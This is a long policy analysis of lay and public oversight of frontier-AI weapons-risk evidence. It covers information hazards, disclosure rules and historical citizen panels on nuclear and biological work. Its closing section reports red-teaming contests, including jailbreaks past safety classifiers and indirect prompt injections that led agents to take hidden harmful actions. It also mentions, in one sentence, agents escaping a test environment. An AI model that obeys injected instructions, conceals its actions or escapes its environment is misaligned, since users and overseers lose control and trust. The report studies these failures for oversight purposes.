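Three of the types matter most for a public discussion of weapons. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help, as physicists once could with the idea of a fission bomb. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out a danger that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options, and a well-publicised debate about defences against one weapon can draw their attention to it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports, for example, that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

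A citizens' panel loses little if its organisers leave hazardous data out of the briefing papers, since participants don't need a genetic sequence to discuss an epidemic. Ideas are harder to contain because a participant can repeat one outside the panel in a sentence. An attention hazard can arise even if participants see only published material. For example, if 100 citizens questioned experts for a week and then published a ranking of the attacks they found most frightening, the ranking would save an attacker some research.

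Heavy-handed secrecy can attract attention too. *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether scientists should have released a finding spreads the finding and reveals to attackers which approaches experts fear. They recommend considering the hazard before the research begins. Public participation would also be safest then, because citizens can help set the rules for publishing dangerous results before there are any results to leak.

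The danger also depends on who might use the information. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, Lewis and colleagues see little harm in publishing what those states could easily discover for themselves. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery, so publishing it could help them. A frontier AI model that helps novices increases the number of people who could use a published detail. But if the model would give anyone that detail on request, withholding it from a citizens' panel does not make anyone safer.

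### Three reasons for withholding information

Organisations may withhold information to keep it from attackers who would use it against the public. Governments may also want to keep it from rival states, sometimes only to hide how much they themselves know. Companies may want to keep it from competitors, or from customers who would think less of the product.

The term "information hazard" covers all these reasons. Bostrom's list includes an "enemy hazard", in which information strengthens an adversary, an "intellectual property hazard", in which one firm obtains another's secrets, and an "embarrassment hazard". A company that hid a bad test result could therefore correctly call the result an information hazard. Most listeners would assume that publishing it would endanger the public, so they should ask whom the information would harm.

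Bostrom accepts that some information could contribute to a catastrophe, but notes that secrecy policies have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets and so have a reason to see publication as a threat.

Secrecy can also delay the correction of a mistake. In 2013, researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Because there was no known treatment, a journal let them publish without the genetic sequence. Withholding the sequence also reduced the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

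Lewis and colleagues describe withholding the sequence as an apparent attempt to act responsibly. But they also quote the geneticist Paul Keim, who wrote in a commentary on the case that it is unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". An outsider could not have told from the missing sequence alone why it was withheld.

Lewis and colleagues do not conclude that scientists should publish everything. They think the botulinum toxin was more likely to become a weapon of terror than to cause a global catastrophe, which favoured at least limited disclosure. They set a higher bar for disclosing a 2001 experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, because a similar change to smallpox could threaten civilisation.

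One of their rules of thumb can partly test a company's reasons for secrecy. High-risk information should let someone do significantly more harm than they could with what is already widely available. The questions in a weapons test may meet that standard, but a missed deadline for an outside review does not, so a company that concealed one on safety grounds would be protecting itself. A model's overall score is harder to judge because publishing it might both embarrass the company and help attackers choose a model.

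### Which questions require dangerous knowledge?

A weapons-risk assessment has to answer several kinds of question, and people could help with many of them without learning anything dangerous.

| Question | Example | What a participant must know | Can it be open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the technical pathway? | Which step in making a weapon does the model make easier? | How to make the weapon | No |
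| Is the test any good? | Do its questions cover the hardest steps? | The questions and the correct answers | No |
| How bad would the outcome be? | How would a town cope if its hospital were full for three months? | Local services, and an assumed number of patients | Mostly |
| Who would bear it? | Who could not afford to stay at home during an epidemic? | How people live and work | Yes |
| What evidence would justify release? | Should two independent teams have to find no meaningful uplift? | What such tests can show and how often they are wrong | Mostly |
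| Did the company keep its promises? | Did the outside review take place before the release? | What the company promised and when it acted | Mostly |

People can judge how much evidence is enough without access to secrets. Suppose each of two teams' tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. Participants could discuss whether that 4% is acceptable without knowing what the teams asked the model, though they would still depend on specialists for the 20% estimate.

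Some of these questions are mostly but not fully open, because participants can create hazards themselves. A group of nurses discussing how their region would cope with an epidemic might name the hospitals that would fail first, information that could help an attacker. The organisers would then need to withhold some of what the nurses told them. Some company promises are also hard for outsiders to check. Anyone can check whether a company published a report on time, but checking whether it secured a model against theft means inspecting its defences.

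The public loses real influence when technical questions are left to specialists, because the answers determine whether there is a danger at all. Yet specialists who have read everything may still disagree about what to do. In 2011, two research teams produced evidence that a deadly bird flu could become transmissible between people. A US advisory board read their papers and recommended against publication. Years of argument followed, and Lewis and colleagues consider the dispute largely unresolved. One side thought the results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains, while the other thought they would help attackers. Part of this disagreement is technical, but part is about how much risk of an attack to accept for better warning of a natural pandemic, which reading the restricted details does not settle.

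Bostrom also suggests that if society restricted some areas of research, less prejudiced outsiders should help choose which ones, since scholars tend to think their own field deserves support. He leaves open whether society should restrict any, because free inquiry has brought great benefits.

### What companies publish and remove in 2026

California's law on frontier models sets a minimum for what the public can see. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so anyone can compare the old and new versions. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer also assesses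 the risk from its internal use of its models and sends summaries to the state's emergency office, but the public cannot obtain these under the state's public records law.

The EU Code gives more information to the regulator than to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and not if the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process.

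Companies also have their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some material removed. The rules on removal differ:

| | Reasons for removing material | Explanation of what is missing | Access to the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Required, as far as those concerns permit | The company must keep it for five years |
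| EU Code | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | The rule on publication does not require one | The AI Office, except where national security law requires redaction |
| Anthropic's policy | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, possibly others | The company discloses every redaction and aims to justify each briefly | The board, many employees and, in some cases, outside reviewers |

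All these rules let companies withhold information for either safety or commercial reasons. Requiring a company to state its reason makes it harder to pass off a trade secret as a danger to the public, but readers still cannot check whether material withheld for "public safety" is actually dangerous. The explanations may also lack detail, and Anthropic warns that many of its own will be "very high-level".

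Anthropic's outside reviewers can check the label because they read the material withheld from the public. They then publish their opinion on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted material matters to their disagreements with the report. The policy requires this review only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the company's conclusions. A model that raised only weapons risks would not trigger the requirement, however much the company redacted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could still request one.

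Lay people cannot serve as these reviewers, because the role requires significant experience of testing AI for dangerous abilities. The EU Code's preamble, however, recognises the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives" of civil society in understanding a model's effects, and mentions agreements to share information while protecting sensitive material. A company could sign such an agreement with a citizens' panel, but the preamble does not require it to.

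### Is judgement empty without the evidence?

A critic could reply that citizens who cannot see the evidence are only judging someone else's summary of it. Suppose a company tells a panel that its model gives novices "limited" help with a weapon. In the company's test, 10% of novices completed a practice task using only the internet, and 30% completed it using the model. The company could also have said that the model tripled their success rate. A panel that is told only that the help is "limited" would be approving the company's wording without knowing the size of the increase.

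Graded disclosure would solve this problem, because the panel could see both percentages without seeing the task. Lewis and colleagues want more options between complete openness and secrecy, and suggest verifying who gets access to particular information. Here, the public might see the percentages, a vetted panel might learn roughly what the task involved, and specialists could examine the task itself.

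But whoever holds the evidence will usually decide what each group sees. Details that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, since an attacker may need several pieces of information and each disclosure leaves fewer to find. Larger panels are more likely to leak. If each member has an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak is about 11% for a panel of 12 and 63% for a panel of 100. Twelve people cannot represent a country well, so organisers would have to give up some secrecy or representativeness. Vetting would reduce leaks, but it might exclude the people who most distrust the authorities.

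A few trusted intermediaries could instead read everything and answer the panel's questions. They could tell the panel that "limited" was misleading without describing the task. ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* proposes something similar, in which responsible AI researchers would help assess a model's likely effects before its release and the findings would be public. It cites as a precedent the process for vetting researchers who request data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

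The panel would then have to judge the intermediaries instead of the evidence. Few people have the expertise, and some of them depend on AI companies for work. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, but it selects the reviewers itself, subject to the trust's approval. Confidentiality also limits what reviewers can explain. A reviewer who rejects a risk estimate because of a proprietary detail can publish the disagreement but not the detail. If a second reviewer accepts the estimate, the panel has little basis for choosing between them. Letting the panel appoint a reviewer and write some of the questions would give the company less control over the answers, but the panel would still struggle to resolve such disagreements.

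Companies could also publish the evidence later, once it is no longer dangerous. This works well for a software flaw, which is of little use to attackers after everyone has fixed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must let outside evaluators who test in good faith publish within 30 business days, unless the risk justifies a longer delay. A company that expects the evidence to be published later also has a reason to write an honest summary now.

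Biological information may never become safe to publish. Lewis and colleagues point out that it can become more hazardous as the techniques needed to use it get cheaper. California's rule does little to help, because it requires companies to keep the full documents for five years but not to publish anything afterward. Evidence that arrives after a model's release also cannot help a panel that has to give advice before it.

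A panel that cannot see the evidence can still recommend what should happen when it is withheld. It could recommend that no company release a model until someone independent has read the full test results and confirmed that the summary is fair. A company worried only about attackers could comply by showing the results to one vetted reviewer, so the rule would mainly inconvenience companies with something else to hide. But if a government had classified the results and refused to let any independent person read them, the rule would block even a safe model. The panel would then have to decide whether to accept that outcome or take the government's word.

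## How have lay people overseen nuclear and biological work that involves restricted information?

Governments have sometimes let outsiders examine hazardous or secret work for themselves. Lay people have served on a city panel, university committees, a presidential inquiry and local boards near nuclear sites. None of these bodies had all three of access to secrets, independence from the people whose work it examined, and the power to stop that work, so a lay body for frontier AI would have no complete model to copy.

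### A city panel on recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The laboratory would have P3 containment, the second-highest of four levels. Critics feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread a new disease, though nobody had ever seen this happen. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study them. The moratorium lasted, with extensions, into early 1977.

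The city manager, James Sullivan, considered two other designs for the board before choosing ordinary residents. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have become a contest to win over the neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and most people who understood the subject already had a view on it. The people he picked included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, and a businessman and former mayor. One member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, so the board had medical expertise, although its members were not experts in recombinant DNA.

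The board had to judge whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that members heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months from senior officials, well-known scientists and laboratory technicians. The first chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

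The members recommended letting the research go ahead under stricter rules than those of the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funds most US biomedical research. Probably the most important addition, which Dalton describes in *DNA, Eventually*, required P3 experiments to use a strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, an idea the board took from a University of Michigan study. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules seemed strict enough for P4, the highest level.

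The board also asked for better evidence. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member, wrote in comments published with Park and Thacher's article that scientists had often argued from analogy or from very little data. Some members doubted that the results of safety tests done under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. They also wanted a national register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could detect illnesses that took years to appear.

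The council made the recommendations law in 1977. Cambridge Day (2026) calls this the country's first local ordinance on genetic experiments. It reports that a successor committee still enforces the city's rules and that 130 biotech companies hold permits there. Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis anywhere. That supports the decision to let the research proceed, but doesn't show the extra precautions were necessary, because laboratories with looser rules had no disaster either.

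Cambridge is good evidence that lay people can judge a technical and largely hypothetical risk, but it is no evidence that they can do so under secrecy, because the NIH rules were public and scientists who opposed the laboratory could legally say so. Park and Thacher think this local opposition was a major reason the board questioned what Harvard and NIH told it. A panel reviewing classified work might struggle to find an opponent who had seen the evidence.

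### Outsiders on biosafety committees

An American institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews risky experiments before they start. At least two members must come from outside the institution, to represent the surrounding community. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a new policy that would keep this requirement and give the two outsiders a vote on a committee of at least five. The policy would also cover research that NIH does not fund, and an institution that broke it could lose funding.

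These outsiders have more formal power than the members of the Cambridge board had, because they vote on specific experiments in advance and can see proposals that the public cannot. But the institution appoints them, and they are usually in a minority. Virginia Tech's *Oct. 14, 2025 Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) list one "local non-affiliated member" present among virologists, parasitologists, safety officers and other specialists. Unaffiliated members can also be specialists themselves, since a retired microbiologist from another university would qualify. Some institutions buy the review from outside. NIH (2026) describes meeting one commercial supplier, Advarra, which mainly reviews research that transfers genes into people.

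The best-known evidence on how these committees perform is old and unflattering. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of them for their minutes. Many sent nothing useful, and some had apparently not been meeting. In one case, the right to request documents did more for the public than seats on a committee. The group's requests in 2007 helped reveal that a worker at Texas A&M University had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory in 2006, and that the university had broken the law by not telling federal authorities. The government suspended the university's research on the most dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

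Since June 2025, NIH has published the names of committee members and has expected institutions to post their minutes online, but perhaps few people read these documents. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) record a half-hour online meeting that no member of the public had asked to attend.

The draft policy of August 2026 would also make institutions publicly post every incident report, but outsiders might take part in fewer decisions. NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) shows that one or a few members could approve some lower-risk research on behalf of the whole committee, including work with unmodified germs in Risk Group 2, which rarely cause serious disease. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for the fall of 2026.

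### A presidential inquiry into secret experiments

The US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had access to state secrets. President Clinton appointed it in January 1994 to investigate experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974, including some in which researchers injected plutonium into hospital patients without their knowledge. The committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* lists the members as 13 experts, in fields such as medicine, ethics and law, and one representative of the general public.

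The public representative was Lois Norris, a retired bank executive from Omaha. She told the committee's first *Public Meeting* (1994) that she had spent more than nine years on the University of Nebraska board that reviews research on human subjects. She was a layperson in radiation science, but she was used to the ethical questions and to working with scientists.

Clinton ordered federal agencies to give the committee any document that might help, even if it was still secret, but finding the documents was harder. The committee's *Supplemental Volume 2* describes about 300 cubic feet of files at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, whose index was itself classified. For files on the military uses of atomic energy, the committee's staff chose folders from a list, and the Department of Energy then read them and forwarded what was relevant. Most or all of the records of the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence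 division had apparently been shredded or burned in the 1970s. The staff did much of the reading, so Norris probably learned most of what she knew about the secret files from them, and they relied partly on the Department of Energy, which was under investigation.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments still found far more than the government had admitted. Its charter listed eight tests of radiation as a weapon and four tests at Los Alamos that released radioactive lanthanum. By October 1994 the committee knew of at least 53 of the first kind and about 250 of the second. It also found that in 1953 the Secretary of Defense had adopted a policy to protect human volunteers in research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, but had stamped it "Top Secret", which made it hard for volunteers to know about or invoke.

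Members of the public contributed more as witnesses than through their one seat on the committee. More than 200 people testified, and none needed a security clearance to describe what had happened to them. The committee used information from the public to identify experiments that the agencies had not listed.

Agencies declassified some of the most important documents at the committee's request, but the committee could not stop the experiments, which had ended decades earlier. It recommended apologies and compensation for some of the subjects, and Clinton apologised when it reported in October 1995. According to the government's response, on the Department of Energy website, the administration also changed rules that had kept documents secret many years longer than necessary.

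A less famous result is a more useful model for AI. In March 1997, President Clinton directed agencies to propose stricter rules for classified research on people. The board reviewing such research would need a member from outside government with the necessary security clearance. Any member who disagreed with an approval could appeal to the head of the agency, and then to the president's science adviser, who could reject the project. An outside member who was outvoted could therefore still make a senior official reconsider the approval.

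### Neighbours of nuclear weapons sites

In the 1990s the Department of Energy set up citizens' advisory boards at sites where the United States had made nuclear weapons or their materials. The department appointed the members, mostly local people, and paid the boards' costs. The boards advised on cleaning up contamination and on what to do with the land afterwards. They had no say over the weapons and worked almost entirely from unclassified documents.

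Lay advisers did not always demand zero risk. At Fernald, a former uranium plant in Ohio, a citizens' task force used a board game in which chips represented contaminated soil. The game showed players how much money and how many truckloads it would take to remove all of it. The members recommended sending the most radioactive waste elsewhere and burying the much larger volume of lightly contaminated soil on the site, near their own homes. The department adopted the plan.

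Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, shows the value of independent technical help. In 1996 the authorities proposed requiring action only where soil contained more than 651 picocuries of plutonium per gram (a picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute). Local people objected, and a citizens' panel obtained federal money to hire its own scientists, who recommended a limit of 35. The final agreement set the limit at 50 for the top three feet of soil. To challenge the official number, the citizens needed a reason to doubt it and enough money to have somebody else do the modelling.

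### France's local information commissions

A 2006 law requires every civil nuclear site in France to have a local information commission. Local elected officials make up at least half of the members, and the rest come from environmental groups, trade unions, business and the professions. Plant operators must answer a commission's questions, though they can withhold legally protected secrets. A commission can also pay for its own measurements and expert studies.

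The commission at Fessenheim, in Alsace, dates from 1977 and hired independent scientists to examine the reactors' ten-yearly safety reviews. But commissions can only give opinions. The national government made the decision to close Fessenheim, which shut in 2020. The commissions' independence also varies, because an official whose town depends on a power station for jobs and taxes may not want to hear that it is unsafe.

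Defence sites have separate commissions with less freedom. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, chairs them, and they receive only the information that military secrecy allows. Residents can partly make up for this by measuring what leaves the site. Near Valduc, a centre in Burgundy that works on nuclear warheads, a local body of elected officials, scientists and associations has commissioned tests for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the environment. The results can show whether the site is contaminating the water without revealing how a warhead works.

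### Access and power

| Body | Access to restricted material | Who chose the members | Power to stop work | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board | Little was restricted; it could ask for plans and reports | City manager | None, but the council had already paused the work | More than four months |
| US biosafety committees | Confidential research proposals | The institution | The committee can refuse approval, but the outsiders can lose the vote | Years, often in short meetings |
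| Radiation experiments committee | Secret federal records, largely through staff | The president | None, because the work was over | 18 months |
| US weapons-site boards | Very little | Department of Energy | None | Years |
| French civil commissions | Operators' documents, except protected secrets | Mostly local government | None | Years |
| French defence commissions | Only what military secrecy allows | The prefect | None | Years |

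Governments gave lay people the most access to secrets when the work was long finished. Where lay people could vote on current work, the host institutions chose them and had more members of their own. One would expect this pattern if officials share information when it can no longer do them much harm, but six kinds of oversight body are too few to prove this explanation.

An oversight panel's formal powers are also a poor guide to its influence. The Cambridge board was purely advisory, yet its recommendations became law because an elected council had asked for them and had halted the research until it received them, so Harvard had a strong reason to cooperate. An advisory panel on AI could have similar influence if a government paused a model's release while the panel worked, but might have almost none if the company had already released the model.

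Members of these bodies needed time, but not a scientific degree, to be useful. A permanent body can apply what it learns from one decision to the next, unlike a one-off exercise such as South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on reactors. Members of a temporary panel can still pass on what they learned. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that three former members of the Cambridge board advised its successor on how to monitor the research.

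### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who live near a nuclear site or laboratory are fairly obvious choices for its local board, and living nearby gives them a reason to keep attending for years. A frontier model has users all over the world, and people who live near the company's offices are in no more danger from it than anyone else. Neighbours of a data centre have a special interest in its noise and its use of water and electricity, but no special interest in whether the model inside can help someone make a weapon.

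People outside Valduc can test the water without permission. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test a released model through its public interface, which outsiders already do. They have nothing to test when a model is unreleased, unless it escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki.

Ownership is a bigger obstacle. Clinton could open the files on radiation experiments because most of them belonged to the government. AI companies own their test results, so a lay body would need a law or a contract to see them. Under the biosafety rules, NIH can attach conditions to its funding that cover even work it has not funded, in university laboratories it does not own. A government could similarly require companies to give a lay body access as a condition of its AI contracts. A company could avoid this by declining the contracts, so a legal duty would be more reliable.

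AI also changes much faster. The moratorium delayed Harvard very little because its new laboratories were not due to open until May or June 1977, though it did affect MIT, which had some laboratories ready. Under the NIH draft, an approval would last up to three years, but AI companies often release several models in a year. A panel that spent four months on each would soon be advising on models that companies had already replaced.

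The speed matters less if the panel's subject changes more slowly than the models. Members could spend four months deciding what evidence a company must have before any release, then only a few days checking whether a particular model met that standard. The Cambridge board similarly wrote conditions that committees could apply to hundreds of experiments, rather than assessing each experiment itself.

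### A lay body with access to secret AI evidence

A body that did read restricted evidence about frontier AI would need at least five things.

The most basic requirement is a legal right to see a company's test results, incident reports and assessments of models that only its own staff use, along with a complete list of the records that exist. Even with a president's order behind it, the radiation committee could not ask for files it didn't know about. If the company chose which folders to send, members might read thousands of pages without seeing the most important one.

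Members would also need their own staff. To check a biological test, for instance, they could hire two specialists likely to disagree and ask each to criticise the other's answer. Opponents of the research volunteered in Cambridge, but in closed meetings somebody would have to be paid to argue against release, preferably by the government or from a levy on companies, so that no single company could cut off the money. The cost need not be large. The charter of the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, a US federal panel, estimated the board's cost at about $4.9 million a year, including staff support.

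A lay oversight body should be set up before it is needed. The Assassination Records Review Board, which in the 1990s examined secret files on the killing of President Kennedy, spent most of its first year setting up and hiring, and its roughly 25 staff had to go through a lengthy security clearance process. A lay body could draw its members by lot from a standing pool of people who already have clearance and training. Publishing how many candidates failed the vetting, and letting those candidates appeal to a judge, would make it harder to use vetting to exclude critics.

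A temporary hold is more realistic than an outright veto, which would give a dozen people a great deal of power over a technology that might also save lives, and which a company would probably fight in court. For example, any three of 12 members could have the power to delay a release for 30 days, and a regulator would have to publish a decision before the delay ended. The members could not ban a model, but they could force a public decision about it. This resembles the appeal in Clinton's 1997 memorandum, which a single member could make. Requiring three members would prevent one member with unusual views from repeatedly delaying releases.

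Finally, members would need permission to share some information with the public. Otherwise, their presence could make a company's decision look more legitimate without informing the public.

### When members cannot speak

Lay people can be shown secret evidence and then barred from telling the public about it, as happened at the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant. In 1989 the FBI raided the plant, and a federal grand jury began to hear evidence of environmental crimes there. Its members were ordinary citizens, with a cattle rancher as foreman, and unlike the advisory boards they could compel witnesses to testify. After more than two years they wanted to charge individuals as well as Rockwell, the company that had run the plant. Prosecutors refused, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. The jurors had learned more about Rocky Flats than almost any other lay people,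 and they wrote a report of their own. But the law on grand jury secrecy forbade them to discuss what they had heard, and some spent years asking the courts to let them explain.

A security clearance differs from grand jury secrecy, but it can also keep people silent. Someone who reads in a secret file that a model is dangerous may have to stay silent even after journalists publish the same fact, because confirming it could be an offence. Even without that threat, a member who enjoys being trusted with secrets, or hopes for another term, may decide that a doubtful case isn't worth contesting.

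One safeguard is to agree on the wording in advance. Before seeing any evidence, the company, the government and the members could approve a few statements that the members may publish whatever they find:

- We received every document we asked for.
- The company's public summary gives a fair account of the evidence.
- At least three of us would delay the release.

Each member would mark each statement true or false. The answers would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. Since everyone would have approved the wording beforehand, nobody could call the statements too sensitive after a bad result. If a company blocked publication anyway, the missing answers would alert the public.

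Even these answers carry some risk, because an attacker can learn from "we would delay the release" which model to try. Members should therefore publish them before the release, when the attacker can't use the model yet. A later warning would be more dangerous and might have to go only to the regulator.

Another safeguard is to give security clearances to only some of the members, for example six of 18, and have them serve as the panel's trusted intermediaries. The other 12 would not know the secrets, so they could speak freely. They could also report that the cleared members had refused to answer a question, such as whether the company had met its own deadline. This arrangement would also leave most seats open to people who could not pass a security check or would not agree to one.

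## When is open red-teaming better than a vetted expert panel?

A lay oversight panel would mostly read other people's test results, but lay people can also do some of the testing. Thousands have tried to break frontier models in public contests, while companies keep other tests for people they have vetted. The formats differ mainly in whom they admit:

| Who may test | What they are best placed to find | Main risks |
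|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Ways past a safeguard that the company never thought of | Worthless reports, entrants with other motives |
| Anyone may apply | Faults that take some knowledge of a field or culture to recognise | The company may turn away the people who would have found most |
| Invited specialists | Technical errors and dangerous abilities, often before release | Few attempts, shared blind spots, ties to the company |
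| Government testers, some with security clearance | Dangerous help that only someone with secret knowledge would recognise | The public learns very little |

### Contests that anyone can enter

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested chatbots from eight developers at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the chatbots, about 74 each (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind in a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. One organiser told KQED, a public broadcaster, that people from different backgrounds think and use language differently, which matters when the attacks consist of ordinary words.

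At the DEF CON 31 generative AI red team challenge, participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists the event's themes as information integrity, privacy and societal harm. The event showed that large numbers of people will test frontier models if given access, but it hardly touched on catastrophic risks.

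Later contests came closer. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents do 44 harmful things, without knowing which of 22 models they were attacking. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and were paid $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025).

A later Gray Swan contest tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini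 2.5 Pro.

At a success rate of 0.5%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success, and someone who made 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. Real attackers would find it harder than the contestants, who could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

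Successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, which suggests that more attempts would have found more attacks, though perhaps not many more kinds of attack. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so an old attack with one word changed could count as new.

Testing many companies' models together also produced a result that no single company's panel could have. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The contest has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a further three-week public bounty on agents as companies deploy them.

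### How much a crowd adds

Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 shows why having many participants helps. The company invited anyone to try to get past a new safeguard on its Claude model and obtain detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a *universal* jailbreak is a single method that works on every question.

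Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight red-teaming questions, and all of them got past the first. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

If the company had instead picked 20 of the 339 participants at random, the chance of including any of the four winners would have been only about 22%. A panel chosen for skill should do better, but for 20 people to have a 90% chance of at least one success, each would need an 11% chance, about nine times the rate in the open challenge. Even that figure assumes they fail independently, and specialists with similar training may all overlook the same thing.

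These crowds were fairly expert. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, call the participants in Gray Swan's first agent contest "expert red teamers", and Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on their results. The advantage of open entry is that organisers don't have to guess beforehand who those people are, so an unknown amateur can win, though most won't.

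Comparing the public challenge with an earlier Anthropic bounty does little to show whether open entry works better than invitation. In the bounty, Anthropic invited outside testers to break a prototype of the same safeguard, and none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak in two months. But if each had had the same chance of finding one as an entrant to the public challenge (1 in 339), a group of 183 would have found none 58% of the time. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions, which probably made it harder to break.

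### What open entry costs

Open entry works best when claimed successes are quick to check. Dziemian and colleagues used software to score the 67,634 submissions they received. A biologist spending half an hour on each would have needed about 20 years. AI has also made worthless submissions easier to produce. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how the platform split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one.

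Some people also join for other reasons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of a later version of Anthropic's safeguard, excluded users whose queries were rarely blocked from its count of test queries, because they might not have been red-teaming. Perhaps most of them just wanted to use a powerful model. A would-be attacker could also use a contest to practise, so organisers need to choose questions whose answers would be safe to reveal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper with the same title as Anthropic's post, reports that the earlier bounty did this with all ten of its questions.

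### Testing by application or invitation

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network took applications from experts but defined expertise broadly. OpenAI (2023) sought people from fields such as chemistry, child safety, anthropology and law, and did not require technical ability or experience with AI. It paid members, chose who would test what, and said as little as five hours a year would be useful. By comparison, participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 11 hours on it on average.

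A vetted expert panel suits faults that take specialist knowledge to recognise. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scientists who examined laboratory protocols that OpenAI's o1 models wrote. Specialists can also test a model before its safeguards are in place, which would be reckless in a public contest. But early access can give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business, and they may not want to annoy the company and lose that access.

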